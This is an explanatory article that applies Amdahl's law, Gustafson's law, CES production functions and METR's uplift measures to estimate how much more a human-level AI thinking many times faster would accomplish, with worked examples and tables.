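# Amdahl's law, Gustafson's law and complementarity models applied to faster minds

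## What a faster mind is, and what the models are asked to predict

Amdahl's law, Gustafson's law, production functions with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) and Baumol's cost disease all describe what happens to a whole when one part speeds up and another does not. The first two come from computer engineering and the other two from economics. They can be used to estimate how much more an AI would get done if it thought about as well as a capable person but many times faster. If thinking makes up three-fifths of a research project and becomes 100 times faster, the highest estimate can be more than twenty times the lowest. Nearly all of the difference comes from what each model holds fixed while the thinking speeds up.

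### Speed, quality and numbers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the fast thinker its usual name, speed superintelligence. Pablo's entry *Speed superintelligence*, in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, condenses Bostrom's definition to a system that can do what a typical human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's simplest case is a whole brain emulation, a computer model detailed enough to reproduce how a brain works, running on fast hardware. In a passage that Milan (2024) reprints in *On the potential of superfast minds*, an emulation at 10,000 times biological speed would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

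A plainer term is *faster mind*, meaning a system that thinks as well as a human but in less clock time. The letter k stands for the factor by which the thinking (or some other part of the work) speeds up, so Bostrom's first emulation has a k of 10,000.

The speed of real AI systems is harder to specify. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put AI systems at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, because they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. Those are rates for handling text, and a system that writes a page quickly may still need many attempts at a hard problem. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which lists speed as one of several abilities that make up general intelligence, found OpenAI's GPT-5 quick at reading, writing and simple sums but slow on speed tests that involved images or other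 material besides text. So a single system can have a large k for prose and a small one for visual tasks. The models use only one value of k, and it's best to treat that value as an assumption.

Speed is only one of the ways a mind can improve. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Bostrom calls the alternatives to speed collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller intellects working together, and quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot. Extra minds help only where a job divides into parts, and they have to spend time communicating. Ten people looking for one fact on the internet find it a little sooner than one person would, while one person working at ten times the speed finds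 it in about a tenth of the time. Quality is hard to quantify, because there is no natural way to say that one mind thinks seven times better than another.

Forecasts about AI tend to bundle speed with greater ability and copying. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, runs as millions of copies, and is fast. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, lists processing speed and exact copying as separate advantages of digital minds, though both grow with computing power. A faster mind in the strict sense is one mind of human ability with a large k, which is much more modest than Amodei's country.

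The modest version matters for proposals to hold AI to human-level thought. Conjecture, an AI safety company, made one such proposal in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), which was to build systems that reason as people do and stay within human abilities, so that the laws and habits that work on people also work on them. A commenter on *Cognitive Emulation* objected that one human-level system at human speed adds nothing an employer couldn't get by hiring somebody, while a thousand of them at a thousand times normal speed are in effect a different system, with dangers of its own. *A couple of questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation* asks whether an AI that writes in seconds what takes a person hours is still at human level. That depends on how much more a system achieves when it thinks faster. If thinking a hundred times faster only doubles or triples what it achieves, then limiting the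 quality of its thought also roughly limits its achievements. If its achievements rise nearly a hundredfold, limiting quality does much less to limit them. Genewein and colleagues lean towards the second view, at least when the systems are numerous as well as fast. They find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster, would fall short of superintelligence.

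### Thought-bound and world-bound work

Clock time is the time a wall clock shows. A mind's own time is the number of hours an ordinary person would need to do the same thinking. When k is 10,000, one second of clock time corresponds to nearly three hours of own time.

Bostrom illustrates this with a friend who drops a teacup. The fast mind watches the cup fall towards the carpet for several hours, and has time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap before it lands. A one-metre fall lasts about 0.45 seconds, so the fast mind would experience it as about 75 minutes rather than several hours. The fast mind can place the order almost instantly, but if the shop delivers the next day, the replacement arrives the next day for both the fast mind and the friend. The fast mind experiences that delay as a wait of about 27 years.

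Thought-bound work, such as choosing a cup, takes as long as the thinking takes. Crosswords, tax returns and mathematical proofs are mostly thought-bound. The length of world-bound work, such as delivery, depends on machines, experiments, materials or other people. Most jobs mix the two. The baker who thinks 100 times faster can settle on a recipe in a moment but still has to leave the cake in the oven for forty minutes. Even the internet search is partly world-bound because pages take time to load, and at a high enough k, loading takes up most of the time. Bostrom's example of a thesis written in an afternoon is plausible for philosophy, but a thesis that rests on two years of observing mice would still take slightly more than two years.

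Laboratory science involves a lot of this waiting. Amodei, who worked as a biologist, points out that cell cultures can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and experiments on people years or even decades. Many experiments also have to run in sequence because each builds on the result of the last, so a bigger laboratory doesn't remove the wait. Genewein and colleagues point out that digital AI researchers working at superhuman speed would also have to run experiments and wait for the results, even, to a lesser degree, when the experiments run on a computer. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a later set of notes from the same reading group, the writer Kevin Kelly thinks that faster thought would speed up progress rather little, because slower processes would soon hold it back.

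*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) illustrates the difference between faster and better thinking with a simulation. Artificial agents had to discover new capabilities by testing, in a digital setting and in a physical one where each test took 100 times longer. Even the simulation's "oracle" needed 902 units of time to finish in the physical setting, against 9.4 in the digital one. The two settings also differed in how rugged the search problem was, so the delay may not account for the whole gap. But in the physical setting, an agent with nine times the intelligence of an ordinary one, on the simulation's own scale, finished up to 8.9 times sooner. Each test took equally long for both agents, so the gain presumably came from needing fewer tests, which is a benefit of better thinking. A faster mind gets that benefit only if many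 extra hours of human-quality thought also lead to better-chosen tests, which is plausible in some fields and doubtful in others. The simulation's parameters are invented, so its numbers illustrate the mechanism but are not real-world measurements.

World-bound work can also speed up by means other than faster thinking. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) divides biomedical research into cognitive and physical tasks, a split much like that between thought-bound and world-bound work, and puts the upper limit for physical tasks at about 25 times today's pace. It bases that figure on the best documented results of robots and automated laboratories, often under favorable conditions. Those robots would have to be built first, and a faster mind would help only indirectly, in that it might design them sooner.

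### Complements and substitutes

A left shoe and a right shoe are complements because each is nearly useless without the other. Bus and train rides to the same office are substitutes, since a commuter can take either. Amodei's example of complements is an air force's pilots and planes, where more pilots add little once the planes have run out. He suggests treating intelligence the same way, by asking which other things become the limit when intelligence is abundant.

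Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how readily one input or task can replace another. The two are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. A *weak link* is a necessary task that has not sped up and that limits the output of the whole job.

Thinking and experiments are not clearly complements or substitutes. A chemist cannot speed up a reaction by thinking, but with more thought may see that two of five planned reactions are unnecessary, so thought can replace some bench work. Amodei expects experiments to limit what intelligence can do in the short run, but thinks intelligence may later find ways around those limits, for instance by learning from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. If he is right, the two inputs can be complements over a month and substitutes over ten years, so anyone who quotes a value of σ should say which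 period it covers.

### A project with 60 hours of thinking and 40 of bench work

Suppose a research project needs 60 hours of thinking and 40 hours of bench work at ordinary pace. The thinking covers reading, designing the experiments, analysing the data and writing up. The bench work covers preparing samples, running instruments and waiting for results. None of the work overlaps, so the project takes 100 hours from start to finish. If the thinking becomes 100 times faster, the top of Amodei's range, the bench work still takes 40 hours. A technician does the bench work, so the mind is free during that time.

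The letter f stands for the share of clock time spent on the part that speeds up. Here f is 0.6 before the speed-up. If the project stays the same, f is far smaller afterwards, because the 60 hours of thinking have shrunk to 36 minutes. Similar-looking formulas use different versions of f, and mixing them up can easily give a wildly wrong answer.

During the technician's 40 hours at the bench, the faster mind has 4,000 hours of its own time, about two years of full-time work for a person. The original project needed only 60 hours of thinking. The four models differ in their assumptions about the remaining thousands of hours.

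Amdahl's law gives the factor by which a fixed job speeds up when processors are added. Gene Amdahl (1967), a computer designer then at IBM, argued that the part of a computation that has to run in sequence caps this speedup.

Gustafson's law holds the time fixed and gives the factor by which the work done in that time grows. John Gustafson pointed out in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988) that people who get a more powerful computer usually run a bigger problem on it.

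A CES production function is a formula for the output that several inputs yield together. It assumes that σ, the ease of substituting one input for another, is the same whether thinking is scarce or plentiful. When σ is low, bench work soon limits the project however much thinking goes in, whereas extra thinking can make up for bench work when σ is high.

Economist William Baumol's cost disease model assumes that productivity growth stays slow in some activities. As other things get cheaper to produce, these activities become relatively more expensive and take a growing share of spending.

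The answers to two questions largely settle which of these assumptions fits a given case. The first question is whether extra thinking can replace the slow part. In the project, could the technician skip some of the 40 hours if some of the 4,000 were spent on simulations or a cleverer design? The second is whether extra fast work is useful even when the slow part stays just as long. A more careful analysis of the same data might be very useful, or the first analysis might already have found everything there was to find. Amodei's example of a field where more thinking helps little is particle physics, which has many ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. An extra 4,000 hours of thinking would be more useful to a mathematician working on an open problem.

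People who forecast the effects of AI often assume an answer to the first question without stating it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that about 1,000 times as much AI research effort would bring more than a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. It then raises the required effort tenfold, to 10,000 times, to allow for physical experiments and the shortage of equipment. That is a cautious adjustment if more thinking can make up for slow experiments. But if some experiments are indispensable and take a fixed time, as Kelly's objection supposes, it is the wrong kind of adjustment, because beyond some point another tenfold increase in thinking barely changes the finishing date.

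## Amdahl's law, Gustafson's law and the 1,024-processor computer

Kelly's objection, that slow experiments would soon hold back a fast thinker, has the same form as an argument Amdahl made about computers in 1967. For over a decade, some engineers had predicted that single computers were near their limit and that significant progress would come from joining many of them. Amdahl argued that improving the single processor was still the better course.

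Amdahl's main evidence was that about 40 percent of the instructions computers executed in everyday use went on what he called data management housekeeping, which is roughly fetching and arranging data rather than calculating with it. That share had hardly changed in ten years. He thought a computer that did only one kind of job might halve it, but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its usual level. Housekeeping steps also seemed to follow one another in sequence, so extra processors could not share them out. If housekeeping is halved to 20 percent of the original running time, the computer can be at most five times as fast as before, even if the calculating takes no time at all. Cutting housekeeping to a third would raise that limit to 7.5. Amdahl put the limit at five to seven.

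Amdahl also estimated that the irregular shapes and uneven materials in real physics problems would make a parallel machine three to ten times slower than its theoretical speed. Price statistics of the time suggested that a computer's performance rose with the square of its cost, so twice the hardware in one machine should bring four times the performance. He calculated that two processors with a shared memory would need 2.2 times the hardware and give only 1.8 times the performance. But he admitted that designers might not know how to use the extra hardware in a single machine.

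The printed paper contains no equations. According to HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl a Personal Tribute* (2015), the formula was in Amdahl's talk, and the name "Amdahl's law" comes from Willis Ware, who quoted the formula three years later in a report for the research institute RAND. Amdahl (2013) set out the original version in a memoir of his career.

The derivation is short. Take a job that lasts one unit of time, of which the part about to speed up takes f. The rest of the job takes 1 − f, before and after. When the fast part runs k times faster, it takes f/k instead of f. The whole job now takes (1 − f) + f/k, and the gain is the old time divided by the new one:

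gain = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

As k grows, f/k shrinks towards zero and the gain approaches its upper limit, 1/(1 − f). In a parallel computer, k is the number of processors and f is the share of the job that they can split evenly. Engineers usually quote the remainder, 1 − f, and call it the serial share.

With many processors, even a small serial share greatly reduces the speedup that the formula predicts. A job with no serial part runs 1,024 times faster on 1,024 processors. If 0.1 percent of the job is serial, the speedup falls by about half, and if 1 percent is serial, it falls to 91.

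### Three programs at Sandia

In 1985 Alan Karp offered $100 to anyone who could make a real scientific program run at least 200 times faster on a general-purpose parallel computer. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing*, a report from May 1988, suggests that he thought this was possible and wanted to encourage people to try. John Gustafson, Gary Montry and Robert Benner of the US government's Sandia National Laboratories won the prize in March 1988. They used an NCUBE/ten, a computer with 1,024 processors that each had half a megabyte of memory.

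The team ran three programs, which simulated a beam bending under a load, a wave hitting a barrier and an unstable flow of gas. Gustafson reported that the programs ran 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016 times faster than on one processor. He put their serial shares at 0.4 to 0.8 percent. At the two ends of that range, Amdahl's formula gives speedups of only about 201 and 111 times.

Gustafson's explanation was that people give bigger computers bigger problems. Engineers divide the object into a finer grid, or simulate more steps, until the run takes about as long as they are willing to wait. The parallel part of the job grows with the number of processors, while loading the program and reading the input take about as long as before. He credited the resulting formula to E. Barsis, a colleague at Sandia.

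For this derivation, f has to be the fast part's share of the run on the *parallel* machine. That run lasts one unit of time, of which the slow part takes 1 − f and the fast part takes f. A single processor would get through the slow part in the same 1 − f, but would need k times as long for the fast part. It would take (1 − f) + fk in total. Since the parallel machine took one unit, that total is also the gain:

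gain = (1 − f) + fk

This formula has no ceiling. Each additional processor adds f to the gain, however many there are already. The two formulas give very different results for 1,024 processors:

| Serial share | Gain by Amdahl's law (share of the one-processor run) | Gain by Gustafson's law (share of the 1,024-processor run) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 506 | 1,023 |
| 0.4% | 201 | 1,020 |
| 0.8% | 111 | 1,016 |
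| 1% | 91 | 1,014 |
| 4% | 24 | 983 |

Gustafson, Montry and Benner (1988), in *Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube*, also timed jobs of a fixed size and reported gains of 637 for the wave program, 519 for the gas and 502 for the beam. The small wave job, on a grid of 192 by 192 points, took three and a half hours on one processor and 20 seconds on all 1,024. The gain of 1,020 came from a grid of 6,144 by 6,144 points, which took the whole machine about three and a half hours. That job needed 340 megabytes of memory, far more than any single processor had, so the team could not time it on one and instead calculated that it would have taken five months. The 1,020 therefore compares a measured time with an estimated one, though the estimate looks reliable because each processor worked at almost the same rate in the large job as it did alone.

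The fixed-size results alone passed Karp's threshold, and they are consistent with Amdahl's formula. They imply serial shares of only 0.06 to 0.1 percent, so Amdahl's estimate of how much work had to be serial was too high for these programs. Clever programming helped a great deal. For example, the team cut the time to load a program onto 512 processors from 61 seconds to 1.33 by having the processors pass it to each other in a branching pattern, instead of loading them one at a time.

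HPCwire also reports that Amdahl never meant his argument to cover machines like this one, in which every processor has its own memory and follows its own instructions. That is a little hard to reconcile with the 1967 paper, in which he begins by arguing against people who wanted to interconnect many computers. He came to accept such machines later in life.

### The same law with two different shares

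Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, showed that the two laws are mathematically the same. They seem to disagree only when someone takes the serial share from the run one law describes and uses it in the other law's formula.

Shi's example is a ten-second run on ten processors, with 6 seconds of serial work and 4 of parallel work, so the serial share is 60 percent. Gustafson's formula gives a speedup of 4.6, while Amdahl's formula with the same share gives 1.6. But a single processor would need 6 seconds for the serial work and 40 for the parallel work, so the serial share of the one-processor run is 6/46, or 13 percent. With that share, Amdahl's formula also gives 4.6.

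The Sandia figures work the same way. Suppose a run on 1,024 processors takes 1,000 seconds, of which 0.4 percent, or 4 seconds, is serial. The other 996 seconds of parallel work would take one processor 996 × 1,024 = 1,019,904 seconds. Adding the 4 serial seconds makes the one-processor run 1,019,908 seconds, or nearly 12 days. The serial share of that run is 4/1,019,908, about 0.0004 percent, and Amdahl's formula then gives a gain of 1,020. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (Lu, 2026) gives the general conversion. If the fast part takes a share f of the parallel run, it takes fk/((1 − f) + fk) of the equivalent one-processor run.

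Shi blamed Gustafson's note for the confusion, and he was partly right. Gustafson used the letter s for both serial shares in the printed version, and presented the Sandia results as evidence against the assumptions behind Amdahl's argument. But Gustafson and his colleagues had made the same conversion as Shi eight years earlier, in their longer paper. They gave the wave program a serial share of 0.34 percent on the parallel machine and 0.0003 percent on a single processor.

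So the disagreement is about whether to hold the job or the time fixed. With the time fixed, you measure the size of the problem, as Gustafson explained in *The consequences of fixed time performance measurement* (1992). Either choice can be reasonable. The current suite of processor tests in *SPEC CPU* (2026) has one score for a workload of constant size and another for one that grows.

Both laws assume that the fast version of a job takes the same steps as the slow one. Shi pointed out that this often fails, and gave sorting as an example. With a simple method, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of items. Splitting a pack of cards into ten piles and sorting each pile therefore takes about a tenth as many comparisons, plus some work to merge the piles. Ten people sorting one pile each could finish far more than ten times faster, but one person sorting all the piles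 would also save most of the comparisons, because the saving comes from the better method. A faster mind that finds a better way to do a job can likewise exceed the speedup given by both formulas, by an amount that neither predicts.

### What a thousandfold gain bought

In practice the Sandia team held the number of simulated steps constant, which isn't quite the same as holding the wait for an answer constant. In the wave program, a grid 32 times finer needs steps 32 times shorter, so following the wave for the same physical time would have taken 32 times as many steps, and nearly five days instead of three and a half hours. The largest beam job needed more than a week to reach a solution, whereas the small one took a single processor four and a half hours.

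An engineer who kept the same running time and simulated the same period of physical time would have gained less. The wave program's arithmetic then grows with the cube of the grid's fineness, so 1,020 times as much arithmetic allows a grid only about ten times finer in each direction. The method's error shrinks roughly in proportion to the grid spacing, so the results would be about ten times more accurate, and only the engineer can judge how much that accuracy is worth.

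### Memory as the limit

Sun and Ni (1992), in *Scalable Problems and Memory-Bounded Speedup*, added a third possibility, in which the job grows until it fills the available memory. On computers like Sandia's, memory often limited the size of a job before the user's patience did. Each processor brings its own memory, so k processors have k times as much. Let G be the factor by which the fast part of the work grows when the job fills that memory, and let f be the fast part's share of the original run on one processor. The work grows from 1 to (1 − f) + fG, and the parallel machine does it in a time of (1 − f) + fG/k. Dividing the work by the time gives:

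gain = ((1 − f) + fG) / ((1 − f) + fG/k)

If the job cannot grow, G is 1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. If the fast work grows in proportion to the number of processors, G equals k and the formula becomes Gustafson's law.

G can also be larger than k. Multiplying two square tables of numbers takes memory proportional to the square of their width and work proportional to the cube. With 1,024 times the memory, the tables can be 32 times wider, and multiplying them takes 32,768 times as much work. The gain is then higher than under Gustafson's law, though the run also takes longer. This assumes that every processor can read all the data without delay. If each processor has to keep its own copy of one of the tables, the copies use up the extra memory. Sun and Ni showed that the work then grows by a factor of at most 5.2, however many processors there are.

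For a thinker, the counterpart of memory is the supply of data and results to think about. The comparison with Sandia's computer is weakest here, because each of the 1,024 processors added memory, while speeding up a mind adds no data. A faster mind is more like a single processor that runs 1,024 times faster but still has half a megabyte of memory. Such a processor would speed up serial steps too, as Amdahl wanted, but it couldn't have held the large wave grid. It could only have run the small grid again with different settings, or for longer.

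### The project with 60 hours of thinking

If the research project from the previous section stays exactly as it is, Amdahl's law applies. With an f of 0.6 and a k of 100, the gain is

1 / (0.4 + 0.6/100) = 1/0.406 ≈ 2.46.

The project now takes 40.6 hours. Even an infinitely fast mind would have to wait 40 hours for the bench work, so the speedup cannot exceed a factor of 2.5. A k of 10, the bottom of Amodei's range, already gives a speedup of 2.17, so a faster mind adds little.

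Gustafson's law applies if the project still fills 100 hours and keeps its 60/40 split of time. The technician works for 40 hours as before, and the mind spends the other 60 thinking at 100 times the ordinary speed. The gain is

0.4 + 0.6 × 100 = 60.4.

At ordinary pace this larger project would take 6,040 hours, with 6,000 hours of thinking and the same 40 hours of bench work. Shi's conversion works here too. Thinking is 6,000/6,040 of that total, and Amdahl's formula with that share also gives 60.4. The two answers differ by a factor of nearly 25 because one is for a project with 60 hours of thinking and the other is for a project with 6,000. Neither answer includes the 4,000 hours of its own time that the mind has while the technician is at the bench, because both laws assume that the slow and fast parts never overlap.

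Sun and Ni's formula covers the cases in between. Suppose the results from the bench can keep the mind usefully busy for some multiple of the original 60 hours:

| Useful thinking, in ordinary hours | G | Clock time of the project | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 40.6 hours | 2.46 |
| 300 | 5 | 43 hours | 7.9 |
| 1,200 | 20 | 52 hours | 23.8 |
| 6,000 | 100 | 100 hours | 60.4 |

If the data run out after 300 hours of thinking, the remaining speed is almost no use. To get near the bottom row, the project would need either very rich data or a question that takes years of thought to settle.

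All of these gains are measured in hours of work, but people don't value a research project by the hours of thought in it. The figure of 60.4 is a real gain only if value grows in proportion to work, so that the larger project is worth 60.4 times as much as the original even though the bench work is the same. If the results improved with the cube root of the work, as accuracy does in the wave program, they would be only about four times better. For a worker who is free to choose new tasks, the value of the speed-up lies between the Amdahl and Gustafson figures.

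*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies both laws to people who work with AI agents. The serial share is the novel part of a task, which needs human judgement, and Amdahl's law limits how much sooner the task can be finished. Gustafson's law describes giving the agents more routine problems to solve in the same time instead, which is useful only while there are more such problems that somebody wants solved.

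Lu builds a similar condition into a model of computer hardware by counting only the share of a workload for which more computing keeps improving the result. In computer graphics, the standard way to draw a scene is easy to spread over many processors, but once the resolution is set and the program has found which objects are visible, more computing adds very little to the picture. Ray tracing, which follows the paths of light, kept improving the picture as the computer traced more rays, but the extra rays added much less once neural networks were trained to clean up a grainy image made from only a few.

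## A worker who can choose new tasks

Amdahl's law applies to a worker who finishes the same job sooner, and Gustafson's law to one whose job grows to fill the time. A worker who gets a faster tool often has more options. An engineer whose programming speeds up can write more programs, spend the saved hours on documents, or start a project that used to take too long to be worth doing.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) models this choice. A worker has a fixed amount of time and a list of tasks, each taking a known number of hours. The worker decides how much of each task to do to get the most value from that time. Value can mean profit, papers produced or anything else the worker wants more of. AI then shortens some of the tasks, and the worker decides again.

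### Three measures of uplift

The model accompanies a May 2026 post by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Uplift is the factor by which a tool raises what a person achieves in a given time, and METR distinguishes three versions. The *uplift on old tasks* is the total time without AI divided by the total time with AI, for all the tasks the worker did before AI arrived. The *uplift on new tasks* is the same ratio for the tasks the worker chooses once AI is available, including any that AI doesn't help with. The *uplift in value* is the value of the new tasks divided by the value of the old ones.

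In METR's example, a software engineer works an eight-hour day and writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program), spending an hour on each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, so now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

The old day's work took eight hours and would now take six, so the uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or 1.33. The new day's work takes eight hours and would have taken twelve without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or 1.50. METR assumes that a day's value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests. The old day was worth √(4 × 4) = 4 and the new one is worth √(4 × 8) = 5.66, so the uplift in value is 1.41.

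With a bigger speed-up the three figures move apart. In METR's more extreme example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it:

| Speed-up of pull requests (k) | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3.00 |

### Amdahl's and Gustafson's laws as limits

The outer columns apply the two laws from computing. The uplift on old tasks compares how long the old workload takes without and with AI, as Amdahl's law does for a fixed job. It equals 1/((1 − f) + f/k), where f is the share of time that the sped-up tasks took before AI. The uplift on new tasks makes the same comparison for the new workload, as Gustafson's law does. It equals (1 − f) + fk, where f is now the share of time that the sped-up tasks take with AI. The engineer's f is 0.5 both before and after, and putting 0.5 into the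 two formulas gives the numbers in those columns.

This parallel with Gustafson's law follows from writing the definitions from METR and from Cunningham and Whitfill in terms of f and k, though neither source draws it. If AI speeds up different tasks by different factors, the same substitution works with a separate share and k for each task.

Shi showed that the two laws give the same answer for any one workload. They give different answers here because the worker has changed the daily workload from equal numbers of documents and pull requests to twice as many pull requests as documents.

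Cunningham and Whitfill prove that, under certain assumptions, the uplift in value is at least the old-task figure and at most the new-task figure. The proof uses revealed preference, comparing what the worker chose with what the worker could have chosen.

With AI, the old day's work takes six hours. The engineer could use the other two to do a third more of everything, for a total of 5.33 documents and 5.33 pull requests. If a third more of everything is worth a third more, that day would be worth 1.33 times the old one. The engineer chose four documents and eight pull requests instead, so the new day must be worth at least that much.

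The same comparison in reverse gives the upper limit. Without AI, the new day's work would take twelve hours. In eight hours, the engineer could have done two-thirds of it, or 2.67 documents and 5.33 pull requests, which would be worth two-thirds as much as the new day. The engineer chose to do four of each instead, so the old day was worth at least two-thirds as much as the new one. The new day is therefore worth at most 1.5 times the old one.

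The theorem was originally about the cost of living. Diewert (2021), in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*, traces it to the Russian economist Konüs, who in 1924 compared the true rise in the cost of living with the price of a fixed basket of goods. Pricing last year's basket at this year's prices overstates the rise, because households can switch to whatever has become relatively cheaper. Pricing this year's basket in both years understates it. In the model of a worker, hours replace money, and the time a task needs replaces its price. A fall in prices corresponds to an uplift, so overstating the new cost of the old basket understates the uplift. Diewert dates the version that puts both limits around a single figure to a 1926 paper by Konüs and Byushgens.

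### What the ordering assumes

The argument assumes that a third more of everything is worth a third more, a property mathematicians call homogeneity of degree one. Diewert calls this fairly restrictive for households, since it implies that people buy everything in the same proportions as they get richer, and they don't. Workers may not keep the same proportions either. Suppose the engineer's employer needs exactly four pull requests a day and, beyond that, values only documents. When pull requests take half an hour, the engineer writes four of them in two hours and six documents in the other six. The uplift on old tasks is still 1.33, but the new day's work would have taken ten hours without AI instead of eight, so the uplift on new tasks is only 1.25. An employer who counts only documents would put the gain at 1.5, because their number rose from four to six.

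Diminishing returns cause a different problem. If doubling all the work raises its value by much less than double, the ratio of values can fall outside the two limits. Cunningham and Whitfill offer an alternative definition of uplift in value, based on how many more hours the worker would have needed, at the old speed, to produce something equally valuable. This measure can stay within the limits when the ratio does not.

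The worker must also know how long each task takes and choose well. METR lists several ways this can fail. People allocate time by how much they think AI helps, and they may be wrong. They may spend time on a tool now because they expect to get better at it later, and employers find it hard to reward exactly what they want. METR warns that such failures could reverse the order of the figures. How to divide a day into tasks is also partly a matter of taste.

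The model also assumes that the time one task takes doesn't depend on who or what did the others. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose a programmer spends half of an eight-hour day writing code and half finding the mistakes in it, and a language model takes over the writing. People may be quicker at finding mistakes in code they wrote themselves, which would also explain why coder and debugger aren't separate jobs. If debugging the unfamiliar code took six hours instead of four, the day's work would shrink from eight hours to six, a speedup of 1.33 rather than the 2 that Amdahl's formula predicts.

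These reservations are serious, but the limits don't depend on the worker choosing perfectly. If choices are roughly sensible and the tasks roughly independent, Amdahl's figure is usually too low for someone who can choose new tasks, and Gustafson's is usually too high. The range between the two can be very wide when k is large. For the project with 60 hours of thinking and 40 of bench work, it runs from 2.46 to 60.4 when k is 100.

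### Narrowing the range with the elasticity of substitution

Where the true gain falls within the range depends on how well doing more of the fast work makes up for doing less of the slow work. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) derives a formula for this from a CES production function, in which the elasticity of substitution σ is the same at every mix of tasks.

Suppose the worker spends h₁ hours on slow work and h₂ on fast work, at speeds A₁ and A₂. Output is

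Y = (α(A₁h₁)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)(A₂h₂)^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where α is the weight of the slow work in the result. The worker gets the most output when the last minute adds the same amount whichever task it goes to. That condition fixes the ratio of hours:

h₂/h₁ = ((1 − α)/α)^σ × (A₂/A₁)^(σ−1).

With the hours divided this way, output per hour comes to

(α^σ × A₁^(σ−1) + (1 − α)^σ × A₂^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1)).

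The two terms inside the brackets are in the same ratio as h₁ and h₂, so the first makes up a share 1 − f of the sum and the second a share f. Making the fast work k times faster multiplies the second term by k^(σ−1). Dividing the new output by the old gives

gain = ((1 − f) + f × k^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1)),

with f measured before the speed-up.

Statisticians use the reciprocal of this formula as a price index, the Lloyd–Moulton index. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, obtain the same formula for a whole economy in which labour can move freely between industries. If each task instead has its own fixed supply of labour or equipment, as AI research may have with computing power, the exponents change and the gain is generally smaller.

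When σ is 0, the formula becomes Amdahl's law. The worker needs slow and fast work in fixed proportions, so extra fast work alone is useless. When σ is 1, the formula divides by zero, but the gain approaches k^f as σ approaches 1. In this case, called Cobb–Douglas, the worker splits time the same way however fast the fast work gets. METR's square-root rule for documents and pull requests is an example. When σ is 2, the gain is (1 − f) + fk, which has the same form as Gustafson's law, except that f is the share before the speed-up rather than after. When the two kinds of work are perfect substitutes, the worker drops the slow work and the gain is k.

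In the research project, f is 0.6 and k is 100. The formula assumes that the laboratory can divide its 100 hours freely between thinking and bench work, so that an hour saved on analysis can go into preparing another sample. This assumption fits a scientist who does both jobs better than it fits the original arrangement, in which a technician does the bench work while the mind is idle.

| σ | Share of time spent thinking afterwards | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
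|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 2.46 | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 2.46 | 4.7 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 60% | 2.46 | 15.8 | 60.4 |
| 2 | 99.3% | 2.46 | 60.4 | 99.3 |

The figure of 60.4 appears twice, with different meanings. Gustafson's law gave 60.4 for a project that kept its 60/40 split of time. A laboratory that chooses to keep that split has a σ of 1, and its gain in value is only 15.8. To reach a gain in value of 60.4, the laboratory would have to be able to replace bench work with thinking so easily that it spent about 40 minutes of its 100 hours at the bench.

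When σ is below 1, the gain has a ceiling. As k grows, k^(σ−1) shrinks to nothing, and the formula approaches

(1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ)).

With a σ of 0, the ceiling on the gain is Amdahl's limit, which is 2.5 for the research project. The ceiling rises to 6.25 at a σ of 0.5 and to about 98 at 0.8. A high ceiling can be of little practical use, because the gain approaches it slowly. At a σ of 0.8 and a k of 100, the gain is only 9.4. Someone who argues that fast minds must hit a limit because thinking and experiments are complements may be right, but that limit may be too far away to matter.

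An observer can estimate σ from how the worker's use of time changes. If thinking became 100 times faster and its share of the worker's time fell from 60 to 13 percent, σ would be about 0.5. If the share stayed at 60 percent, σ would be 1, and if it rose, σ would be above 1. Economists use spending shares in a similar way to study whole industries. The estimate applies only to the range of speeds observed, because real workers may not have the same σ at every speed.

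### A fivefold speed-up on a tenth of the work

Cunningham calculated the gain from making a tenth of a person's work five times faster, once for a tenth of the time before AI and once for a tenth of the time afterwards:

| σ | Gain if the work took 10% of time before | Gain if it takes 10% of time afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 8.7% |
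| Perfect substitutes | 400% | impossible |

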